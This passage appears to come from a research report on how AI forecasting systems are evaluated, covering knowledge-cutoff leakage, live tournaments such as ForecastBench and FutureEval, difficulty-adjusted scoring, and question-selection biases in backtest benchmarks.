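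GPT-4o's score drops on October 29, 2023, almost exactly at its stated cutoff, but the model declined to answer 99 percent of the questions about events after that date. The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure to answer correctly, so it would miss knowledge like that suggested by the Biden and Xi example. Pęzik and colleagues report refusal rates for this reason.

Occasional correct answers after a drop are also hard to interpret. One model they examined got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. They attribute these to guessing and grading errors, which is plausible because some questions had only two possible answers. But correct answers from a few leaked facts would look the same, and the algorithm would ignore those too.

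Pęzik and colleagues describe their result as the earliest probable end of the training data, so evaluators should use it only to move the safe date later, as when a probe finds knowledge after the stated cutoff. The probe found no knowledge from the last ten months before GPT-OSS-120B's stated cutoff, but evaluators should still avoid questions from that period. The benchmark's questions come from stories that an average of ten news outlets covered, and a model may know more or less about the subjects in a particular forecasting test.

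### Three rules for the earliest safe date

An evaluator can include questions starting from the stated cutoff, from a few months after it, or from the model's release date. Starting at the stated cutoff keeps the most questions, but it doesn't prevent leakage if the date is wrong or covers only pretraining. Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months. This would have been enough for Grok-3 but perhaps not for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

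The release date is the safest cutoff to use because a model's weights cannot contain text written after the developer fixed them. This holds only if the weights stay the same, which is certain for a downloaded model but harder to verify for one behind an API. Paleka and colleagues say that the vast majority of developers do not change a version's weights after release. Evaluators should still request an exact version, because Anthropic's documentation from 2025 describes shorter model names that switch to the newest version. Evaluators testing an app also need to watch for changes to the system prompt.

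Suppose an evaluator wants to compare Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 closed-book on December 1, 2026, and has 100 suitable questions for each month. Fable 5 has a stated cutoff of January 2026 and came out on June 9. Fable 5.1 has a stated cutoff of June 2026 and came out on September 1. Since Anthropic gives only the month of each cutoff, the evaluator should assume that the data run to the end of that month. The table shows the first safe resolution date under each rule and the number of questions that have resolved since then.

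| Rule | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | February 1 (1,000) | July 1 (500) | July 1 (500) |
| Cutoff plus three months | May 1 (700) | September 2 (about 300) | September 2 (about 300) |
| Release date | June 10 (570) | September 2 (about 300) | September 2 (about 300) |

An evaluator who wants to use the same questions for both models has to count from the later date. A full three-month buffer for Fable 5.1 would last until the end of September, but the evaluator has no reason to wait past the release date, so the last two rules give the same result.

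Adding GPT-6 Astra would not affect the first row, because its stated cutoff is in April. But *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Amazon Web Services, gives the model's launch date as September 8, so the comparison would have to start a week later under the release-date rule.

The table considers only when questions resolve. If information from any time after the forecast date counts as leakage, the forecast date must also come after the cutoff. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, a framework for backtests, express this condition as:

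κ ≤ χ < τ

Here κ is the model's stated cutoff, χ is the forecast date and τ is the resolution date. The condition excludes more questions as the gap between forecast and resolution grows. With a three-month gap, the stated-cutoff rule would leave 200 questions for the two Fable models, and the release-date rule would leave none until December 2. Ma and colleagues lose very few questions because they set the forecast date one day before resolution, but this tests only very short-range forecasting.

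The release date seems worth using for a published claim about forecasting skill, despite its drawbacks, because the other rules depend on information that outsiders cannot check. A buffer may be good enough for a developer who is comparing early versions of a forecasting system and will test the final version later.

### Shrinking pools and expired questions

The number of safe questions depends partly on how long a developer takes to release a model after its training data ends. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came out about nine months after its stated cutoff. At 100 questions a month, an evaluator using that cutoff would have had about 900 safe questions on release day. For Fable 5.1, the gap was two months, which would have left 200. Under the release-date rule, the evaluator would have had no safe questions for either model on the day it came out.

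Paleka and colleagues describe a general trend toward shorter gaps, though it is not uniform. Anthropic lists the same June 2026 cutoff for Fable 5.2 as for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.2 came out later. New models also arrive quickly. Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 after twelve weeks, so only about 280 questions had accumulated for Fable 5 by then under the release-date rule.

Cutting the pool from 1,000 questions to 300 widens the margin of error by a factor of about 1.8, or more if many of the questions depend on the same events. Paleka and colleagues add that a short window allows only short-range questions, and success on those may not carry over to longer-range ones. If developers began updating their models continuously, backtests might become impossible.

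Question sets also expire as newer models come out with later cutoffs. In the example, the 500 questions that resolved between February and June are safe for Fable 5 under the stated-cutoff rule, but all are exposed for Fable 5.1.

The problem grows with the number of models in a comparison. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models with stated cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025. It left out questions that resolved between the earliest and latest cutoffs, so that every model could have learned the outcomes of the earlier questions and none could have learned those of the later ones. This left about 201 questions from before the cutoffs and 276 from after. All came from forecasting tournaments held between 2023 and 2025, so adding Fable 5.1 would leave no questions from after every model's cutoff. The paper also found that instructing a model to ignore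 later events does not make old questions safe to use.

Ma and colleagues instead decide which questions are safe for each model separately. This preserves more questions, but two models may be scored on questions from different periods, one of which may have been easier to forecast. To compare a new model with older ones on equal terms, an evaluator has to run them all on new questions. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5 available until at least June 9, 2027, but its commitment for Haiku 4.5 ended on October 15, 2026. Even if an older model is still available, a lower score on the new questions may be due to its older knowledge rather than less skill.

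## How live tournaments lock forecasts before outcomes exist

The organizers of a live tournament collect and store all forecasts before the outcomes exist, so nobody needs to know a model's knowledge cutoff. Models with very different cutoffs can therefore answer the same questions.

### A round from start to finish

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024, compares language models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe the procedure, which is almost fully automatic and starts a new round every two weeks. For the round of September 28, 2025, the rules give these dates:

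| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 18, 2025 | The system draws the questions and records current prices and data values |
| September 27, 2025 | AI teams receive the questions |
| September 28, 2025 | Deadline for forecasts |
| October 5, 2025 | The first questions resolve |
| November 17, 2025 | Models that entered in this round join the main leaderboard |
| September 2035 | The last ten-year questions resolve |

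The questions come from a bank to which the system adds new questions every night and from which it removes resolved ones. The system builds each set ten days early because a survey of human forecasters takes time to prepare. AI teams get only 24 hours to answer, which leaves little time to game the test. Each set is also too large to answer by hand in a day, with 1,000 questions in the original design and 500 now.

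After the deadline, the system collects outcomes every night and updates the scores. Some questions take years to resolve, so the original design provisionally scores forecasts on open prediction-market questions against the market's price from the day before. Karger and colleagues justify this by noting that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer.

### What the deadline rules out

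An outcome that does not exist at the forecast deadline cannot be in a model's weights or its search results, and the people who chose the questions could not have known it. This holds even if the developer updates the model every week.

The guarantee depends on when people can know the outcome, which may be well before the official resolution date. One question in the September 28 round asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June 2 and September 30. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give it as an example of the benchmark's questions. At the deadline, only about three days of the question's period remained. Forecasters may legitimately use news from the previous four months, but a correct answer then shows little foresight.

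The answer a forecast is scored against can change after the forecast is locked. ForecastBench scores questions about statistics against the latest available data, which may later be revised. An organizer can keep the answer fixed by specifying in advance that questions will be scored against the first published figure.

The deadline also does not show how a forecaster arrived at a number. An entrant can copy a market price, or submit many versions of a system and advertise the luckiest one.

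The protection covers only forecasts made before the deadline. Running a model released in 2026 on the September 2025 questions is an ordinary backtest, and the institute does not add such forecasts to the leaderboard. The forecasts it stored at the time were made before the outcomes existed, so the archive is a useful reference for measuring leakage elsewhere.

### ForecastBench's questions and leaderboards

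Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. The system generates dataset questions by filling in templates with series from five sources, including US economic statistics, share prices and a database of political violence. One question was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before December 27, 2025. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight resolution dates, from one week to ten years after the deadline.

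The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, all of which publish crowd forecasts. Some are about one-off events, such as a human setting foot on Mars by 2030. Each market question needs only one probability. The two types count equally toward the overall score.

In October 2025, the institute split the results into two leaderboards. Models on the baseline leaderboard have no search or other tools and do not see market prices. The tournament leaderboard allows any aid, including search, extra training and combinations of several models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, report that xAI gave its Grok model web search and a programming tool, then averaged eight forecasts per question. Tournament entries also receive the market price from the day the system built the question set, ten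 days before the deadline. The institute plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data.

A new model cannot appear on these leaderboards until 50 days after its first forecasts. Bastani and colleagues found that they need about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. A preliminary leaderboard, which excludes market questions, shows results once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days.

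Early results can be misleading. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March. By mid-April, three of them had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. Dominus reports from the institute's own analysis that even after the 50-day wait, only about 70 percent of the top quarter on market questions keep their place.

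### How other tournaments differ

Live tournaments that lock forecasts in the same way can still measure different abilities, depending on how long entrants have and what information they may use.

| | ForecastBench | FutureEval | Prophet Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 24 hours for 500 questions | 90 minutes for each question | Scheduled times before each event resolves |
| Search | Allowed on the tournament leaderboard | Each bot does its own | One search agent gathers material for all models |
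| Human comparison | Superforecasters in July 2024 | Professionals on a third of the same questions | The market price |

FutureEval is a series of tournaments for forecasting bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus launched one question every two hours, day and night. Each stayed open for 90 minutes, so a bot had to find information and answer without human help. There were 173 bots and 327 questions, of which Metaculus canceled 30 and scored 297. The set included yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and numerical ones, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

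Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the scored questions. They had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes. Both groups could therefore use roughly the same news in their final forecasts. Metaculus kept the Pros' forecasts hidden so that bots could not copy them. In an earlier tournament that shared questions with a public competition, Metaculus had the bots answer before it revealed the crowd's forecast.

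Prophet Arena, described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), separates the ability to forecast from the ability to search. It adds 20 events a day from active prediction markets and sets times when models must forecast each one. A single search agent collects recent news reports, and every model receives the same reports along with the latest market prices and trading volumes. Differences in score then reflect how well the models use the evidence, but if the search agent misses an important report, none of the models receive it.

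The first evaluation covered 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts made too close to an event's resolution, which helps with questions that are almost decided at the deadline.

FutureX also uses live events, but models submit a single answer instead of a probability, according to Yang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. If an event happens, a model that assigned it a 55 percent probability gets the same credit as one that assigned it 95 percent, so this kind of test cannot measure whether a model is well calibrated.

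### The price of locking

Live tournaments take months to produce results. Metaculus ran the spring tournament from January 7 to April 15, and the last questions resolved in May. Its analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), came out on September 2. Nearly all the leading bots whose makers answered a survey had used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra six days after the analysis appeared.

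The delay makes it hard for developers to improve a system. FutureSearch, which enters these tournaments and sells its own forecaster, describes the problem in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). A team that changes its bot's prompt waits months to find out whether the change helped, and by then the news, the questions and the competing bots have all changed. Nobody can repeat the old round with the old prompt, because its outcomes are now public. FutureSearch therefore develops its system on backtests and treats live tournaments as the final test.

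Makers of FutureEval bots may also update them during a season, so a bot's final score can be an average over several versions.

Live tournaments may also have too few questions to detect small leads. On 1,810 backtest questions, FutureSearch's system beat the best competing model by about 0.010 Brier points, with a margin of error of about 0.003. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so if live questions vary as much as the backtest questions, it would be about 0.007 on the spring tournament's 297 questions and about 0.013 on the 99 that the Pros answered. A lead of 0.010 would then be too small to detect on those 99 questions, although FutureSearch considers a lasting lead of that size substantial.

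Long-range forecasts take the longest to resolve, so a leaderboard provides little evidence yet about how accurate forecasts are several years ahead. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, and that most of the resolved ones were short-range or came from datasets.

### Comparing forecasters who share no questions

Since each round asks new questions, a model can score well just by entering an easy round. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the leading AI systems of 2026 have answered none of those questions. The institute compares the two groups with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of how hard each question was.

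For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the estimate is the market's own Brier score:

Adjusted score = (p − o)² − (m − o)²

Here p is the forecast, m is the market price on the day forecasts are due, and o is the outcome. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. Suppose two models each answer one question, and both events happen:

| | Market price | Forecast | Brier score | Market's Brier score | Adjusted score |
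|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | +0.0125 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |

Model A has the better raw score because its question was easy. After the adjustment, Model B is ahead because it improved on the market's forecast, while Model A did worse than the market.

Dominus applied the institute's method to the results as of August 11, 2026. On the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, scored −0.0220 on its own set of later questions.

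Dataset questions have no market price. The institute instead estimates difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered, using a two-way fixed effects model:

sᵢq = aᵢ + d_q + error

Here, sᵢq is forecaster i's Brier score on question q, aᵢ measures how inaccurate the forecaster generally is, and d_q measures how hard the question is. Forecasters who took part in several rounds make it possible to compare scores across rounds. If the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on shared questions, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.02 on later ones, the method puts the superforecasters 0.01 ahead of the new model.

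The comparison works only if the models in the middle perform consistently. Their scores may drop as their knowledge becomes outdated, which could make the questions look harder than they are. Dominus reports that the institute excludes models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that rankings become less certain as the overlap shrinks.

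In the institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. But the market adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 0.5. Forecasters who answered a set with many such questions could therefore look better than they are. The effect on the superforecasters' score was only about 0.0006, because their set did not have an unusual share of questions that favored them.

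The institute publishes the results on another scale, which makes comparisons over time harder. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index in March 2026:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 50 percent, and one with perfect foresight scores 100 percent. Before converting an adjusted market score, the institute adds the average difficulty of all the market questions, which was about 0.077 in August. For the superforecasters, that gives (1 − √0.0596) × 100, or 75.6 percent. Their market score in April was 80.3 percent. Their forecasts had not changed since then, but the average difficulty had risen by more than a third, so only scores from the same day are comparable.

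### The standings in 2026

FutureEval provides the most direct comparison because its Pros and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus takes the ten best bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer, which keeps luck on the shared questions from influencing who makes the team. It then combines each group's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and calculates a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the formula is:

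Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Negative scores mean the Pros did better. If the Pros gave a probability of 0.60 to an event that happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 0.49, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 0.593.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
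| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros won by a statistically significant margin in three of the first four tournaments, but in neither of the last two. In spring 2026, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are consistent with a modest lead for either side. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports an even closer result, though the change since spring is well within the range of chance. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

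On ForecastBench, too, the superforecasters' lead has shrunk. In October 2025, their adjusted Brier score was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By January 2026, the gap was 0.017. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41 percent of the time.

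Cassi AI's system was also the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It was still ahead in August, by 76.6 to 75.6 percent. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment, since models have an advantage on dataset questions, where they can look up large amounts of data.

However, a test that finds no significant difference does not show that two forecasters are equally good. Half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on just 57 market questions, so the test could easily miss a real difference. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

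Good Judgment disputed the announcement a week later in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the AI systems keep improving, while the human scores all come from July 2024. It also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although research has found that teams do better. In its April critique, it said about eight people had answered each question, half the minimum it uses for clients. Another complaint is that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, resemble dataset questions.

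The institute had already conceded part of this in its July announcement, saying that the comparison with 2024 is a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. It does not seem to have answered Good Judgment's complaint about the lack of teamwork.

The age of the human scores could favor either side. On market questions, each side's score depends on how far it beat the market at the time. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given amount is harder now, so the old scores make the superforecasters look too good. If markets have become less accurate, the bias favors the AI systems. The complaint about teamwork seems stronger because more recent data would not fix it. The results support parity with superforecasters working mostly alone, which is a lower standard than matching a team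 that discusses and updates its forecasts.

Competitions with current human forecasters suggest that the gap between AI and human forecasters really is narrowing. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20, with a human second and bots in five of the top ten places. The competition was still under way, and de Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The FutureEval results are better evidence that they equal the best humans than that they beat them.

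The institute appears to have published no results from its new superforecaster round by early December 2026. Good Judgment argues that the results of another round in the same format would also go out of date. It has instead proposed a continuing competition in which people and AI systems can update their forecasts, on questions that decision-makers choose.

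## Choosing backtest questions that do not give away their answers

People who build a backtest choose its questions after the events, and their choice can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. A system can deduce an answer from the question's presence in the test, even if it has learned nothing about the event from training or search.

### When only one answer could be known

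Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Her death in September 2022 resolved the question, so a backtest run in 2025 could include it. But she would not have turned 100 until April 2026. If she had still been alive in 2025, the question would have been open and the backtest could not have included it. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore answer "no" with certainty, without knowing anything about her health.

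The same question became fair in April 2026. Since then, either answer could have been on record, so including the question in a test no longer gives away the answer.

Paleka and colleagues compare the situation to meeting a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveler already knows the answer, it must be "yes", because nobody could be sure of a "no" until 2040.

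Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline are especially likely to give away their answers. They can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but they usually can't resolve "no" until it passes. Suppose a platform has 100 questions about whether different events will happen by the end of 2030, and 10 of those events have already happened. An evaluator who collects resolved questions gets only those 10, all with the answer "yes".

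Suppose also that 30 of the 100 events happen by the deadline, and that a good forecaster gave each of the 100 a probability of 0.3. The table compares this forecaster with one who knows the selection rule and always answers 1.

| Forecast for every question | Brier score on the 10 resolved questions | Brier score on all 100 after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the backtest, the good forecaster does far worse than someone who always says 0.5, and the one who exploits the rule looks perfect. The ranking is reversed on the full set.

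### Audits of three question sets

Paleka and colleagues looked for this problem in published tests. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used platform questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but did not require their deadlines to fall in that period too. The set could therefore include a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could hardly have resolved "no" by January 2024. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions had resolved early, so answering them took no forecasting.

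They also examined the questions in *PROPHET* (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025). All had resolved by August 2024, and at least 10 percent were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that. This figure applies to an early version of the dataset. A revised version uses Polymarket questions that resolved in January 2025, but it still selects questions by when they resolved, so knowing the resolution date may still give away some answers.

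Paleka and colleagues do not say how they counted in either case. Comparing deadlines with resolution dates is straightforward, but deciding whether a question is trivial takes some judgment.

These shares are large enough to matter. If a system normally averages 0.20 on the affected questions and deducing the answers lowers that to 0, its overall score improves by about 0.008 when those questions make up 3.8 percent of the test, and by 0.020 when they make up 10 percent. FutureSearch considers a lasting lead of 0.010 substantial. However, Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that such flaws improved any published result.

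Their third audit covered Daily Oracle, a benchmark built from daily news and introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024). A language model reads an article and writes questions that the article answers, phrased as if the event had not yet happened. To check whether these questions contain shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news articles. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

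| Question source | Format | Accuracy by chance | DeBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle | Four options | 25% | Up to 80% |
| Daily Oracle's method, repeated with newer models and better prompts | Four options | 25% | 55% |
| Manifold | Yes or no | 50% | 59% |
| Metaculus | Yes or no | 50% | 55% |

The paper's main text also reports accuracies over 80 percent on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, but the appendix on the method gives no separate figure for them. The result for four-option questions is more striking because a guess is much less likely to be right.

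Paleka and colleagues believe that DeBERTa learned only easy shortcuts. Some of its success could be legitimate, since a model trained on last month's questions may learn which teams are winning or which bills are advancing. But that knowledge should also have helped on Manifold and Metaculus, where its accuracy was not far above chance.

### What goes wrong when questions come from later news

News reports mostly cover things that happened. A newspaper will report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. The answers to questions written from such reports therefore tend to be "yes".

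Questions generated from news articles also tend to contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One Daily Oracle question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A forecaster who considered only the event itself would put the probability close to zero, but one who knew that the question was generated from a news article would answer "yes" and be right. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call this judgment inherently subjective.

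Dai and colleagues tried to balance the answers by having the model write one "yes" and one "no" question per article. This makes the totals equal, but a question's wording can still reveal its answer. One question asks whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's New York trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". The phrase suggests that the model started from an article naming Cohen and negated that fact to produce a "no" question. Paleka and colleagues discuss a similar fix, adding slightly altered copies of each question that resolve the other way, but call it incomplete because the questions remain too specific.

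Filters catch only some of these problems. In Daily Oracle, a language model gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, one of which is that the question reveals no later information. A question needs 13 of the 14 points, so it can lose a point for leakage and still pass.

Another criterion is that nobody could have answered the question for certain before the article came out. Four people applied the criteria to 60 questions, and their agreement on this criterion was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.02, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa can also be low when nearly all questions get the same rating, so the result does not prove that the criterion is useless, but it gives no evidence that people can apply it consistently.

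In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) report a cruder leak. They had a model write questions with short answers, such as a name or place, and told it not to reveal the answer. Over 40 percent of the questions they selected still contained the answer word for word, for instance in the background section. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90 percent of these, and a text search removed the rest.

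Training a forecasting model on 30,000 questions without first removing the leaks made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the text. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed made it better.

Late reporting causes a different error. If an article in June describes something that happened in April, a question dated by the article will appear to resolve in June, and a system allowed to use news up to May can read the answer. For their final test, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web search find the earliest date on which each answer was known. They kept only questions that had actually resolved after May 2025, which left 64 percent. After a manual check, 302 of the original 1,000 remained.

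Questions written from later news also leave out things that disappeared. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But few journalists write about a company after it closes, so a question writer working from late-2025 news is unlikely to ask about it. The test then underrepresents failures, which favors forecasters who assume that companies survive.

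Finance researchers call this survivorship bias. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) tested a trading strategy on the 252 current members of an Indian small-company index, and then on all 1,437 companies that had belonged to it during the nine-year study period. The strategy returned 26.17 percent a year on the current members and 21.23 percent on the full list. Some of the companies missing from the current list had grown too large for the index, so failures alone do not explain the difference.

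Tests of AI trading systems can have the same fault. According to *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, one system, FinCon, chose only from stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods. An investor at the start of the test could not have known which companies would get that much coverage. The review notes that nobody has estimated how much this selection affected FinCon's returns.

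### Selecting questions that the evidence got right

A question that was fair when asked can become unfair if an evaluator uses the answers to decide which questions to keep. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) raises this objection to HINDCAST, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues that keeps only Polymarket questions for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. The revised version of PROPHET, by Tao and colleagues, similarly selects questions by how strongly the collected news articles support the known answer, in order to remove questions that nobody could have answered from the articles.

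Such a filter removes upsets. Suppose the evidence favors one side with a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 questions, and that side wins 80 times. If the evaluator drops the 20 upsets, a forecaster who always gives the favorite 0.8 scores 0.04, and one who always gives it 1 scores a perfect 0. On all 100 questions, they would score 0.16 and 0.20. The filter therefore rewards overconfidence, and a system built with the filter in mind can assign a probability of 1 to whichever side the evidence favors.

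An evaluator can avoid this by not looking at the answer when judging whether there is enough evidence. Some hard or unpredictable questions will then remain in the set, as they would in real forecasting.

### Selection rules that do not depend on the outcome

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. In practice, this usually means selecting questions whose deadlines have passed, rather than all questions that have resolved. This would exclude all 100 questions about 2030, including the 10 that have resolved. A question with a deadline of June 2026 could stay, even if it resolved "yes" in February, because a "no" would also be known by now.

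This rule adds to the shortage of long-range questions, since every deadline must fall between the forecast date and the day of the test.

Questions can also go missing because a platform cancels them or never settles them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of Manifold markets about people's own goals, started with 140,090 yes-or-no markets, of which 98,456 had resolved "yes" or "no". To check whether selection affected the results, it added back markets without such an outcome, first treating them all as "no" and then all as "yes". Evaluators of forecasting systems could run the same check. If the ranking of two systems changes between the two cases, the resolved questions alone are not enough to show which is better.

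The best protection for newly written questions is to write them before the outcomes exist. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) also started mostly from news articles, but used recent ones about developments still under way. In five days in autumn 2025, their system drafted 14,073 questions that would resolve by the end of the year, and kept 1,499 after checks for quality and duplicates. In January 2026, 29.1 percent resolved "yes", close to Metaculus's usual share of about 30 percent. But the researchers had to wait more than three months for the complete results.

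Evaluators who cannot wait for new events can write questions from documents that predate the outcomes. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used the plans that economists file before running an experiment. Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from these plans and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, and neither received the finished papers. This produced 14,103 questions covering 39 papers, but it left out experiments that never led to a paper. The model that writes the questions may also have learned the results in training, so its training data should predate the outcomes too.

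### FABench's procedure

FABench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, combines several of these rules. Its 287 yes-or-no questions have a forecast date of July 1, 2026. AI agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 came from Polymarket. The next section describes the benchmark's search environment.

The first step is to find events due after July 1. For scheduled announcements, such as company earnings and economic statistics, an agent picks from calendars published before the forecast date. The company questions cover 45 of the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies, taken in a fixed order from lists published before July. This keeps the question writer from choosing companies that later had surprising results.

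A template then turns each announcement into a question. One asks whether the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter will exceed 0.6 percent, the figure first published for the previous quarter. A writer who had already seen the new figure could pick a threshold that makes the question easy or produces a particular answer. FABench prevents this with fixed rules:

| Subject | Threshold |
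|---|---|
| Economic statistics | The latest first-published value |
| Central bank decisions | The interest rate in force on July 1 |
| Company earnings | The midpoint of the company's own forecast, or last year's earnings per share if it gave none |
| Market prices | The closing price on June 30 |
| Weather | The same month of 2025, or the official normal value |
| Film openings | The opening of the predecessor film |

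The threshold for Disney's live-action *Moana* was $56.6 million, and the models gave probabilities of 0.72 to 0.99 that the film would pass it. The film took $43.1 million on its opening weekend, below every published forecast.

A fixed rule can still produce more of one answer than the other. Companies often beat their own forecasts, for example, so the rule for earnings probably produces more "yes" than "no" answers. A forecaster could have known this on July 1, so using it is legitimate.

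For one-off events, such as elections and drug approvals, the agent searches news and event calendars from before the forecast date. The workflow also uses Polymarket questions that were open then, in their original wording. The market's price just before July 1 serves as a crowd forecast for the same question.

A second agent, which has no web search, then checks that each question is unambiguous and was still open on July 1. Each question names in advance the source used to determine its outcome after the event. The agents produced 292 candidates, of which 31 were discarded and 7 were still unresolved.

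### Where FABench departs from its own rules

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions. In the first round, agents searched the open web to write questions about geopolitics, sports, culture, health and weather. They had to use sources from before July 1 only in the second round, which covered politics, technology, finance, the economy and more health topics. The first round produced at least 56 of the 254 agent-written questions, plus some of the 21 on health.

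The answers show no obvious sign of bias. Excluding health, which belongs to both rounds, 62 percent of questions resolved "yes" in each round's subjects, including the Polymarket questions on them. But a writer who knows the outcomes can bias the questions without changing that share. For example, the rule for film openings fixes the threshold, but the writer still chooses which films to ask about.

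Human experts also chose the final Polymarket questions from markets that had already resolved. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the experts could see the outcomes.

FABench also seems to have the Queen Elizabeth problem. Its deadlines run up to 184 days after July 1, to the end of December, yet every question had resolved by September 17, so a question with a later deadline could be included only if it resolved early. For example, Wang and colleagues cite a Polymarket question on whether GPT-6 will be released by September 30. If OpenAI had not launched GPT-6 Astra on September 8, that question would still have been open in mid-September and would have been left out.

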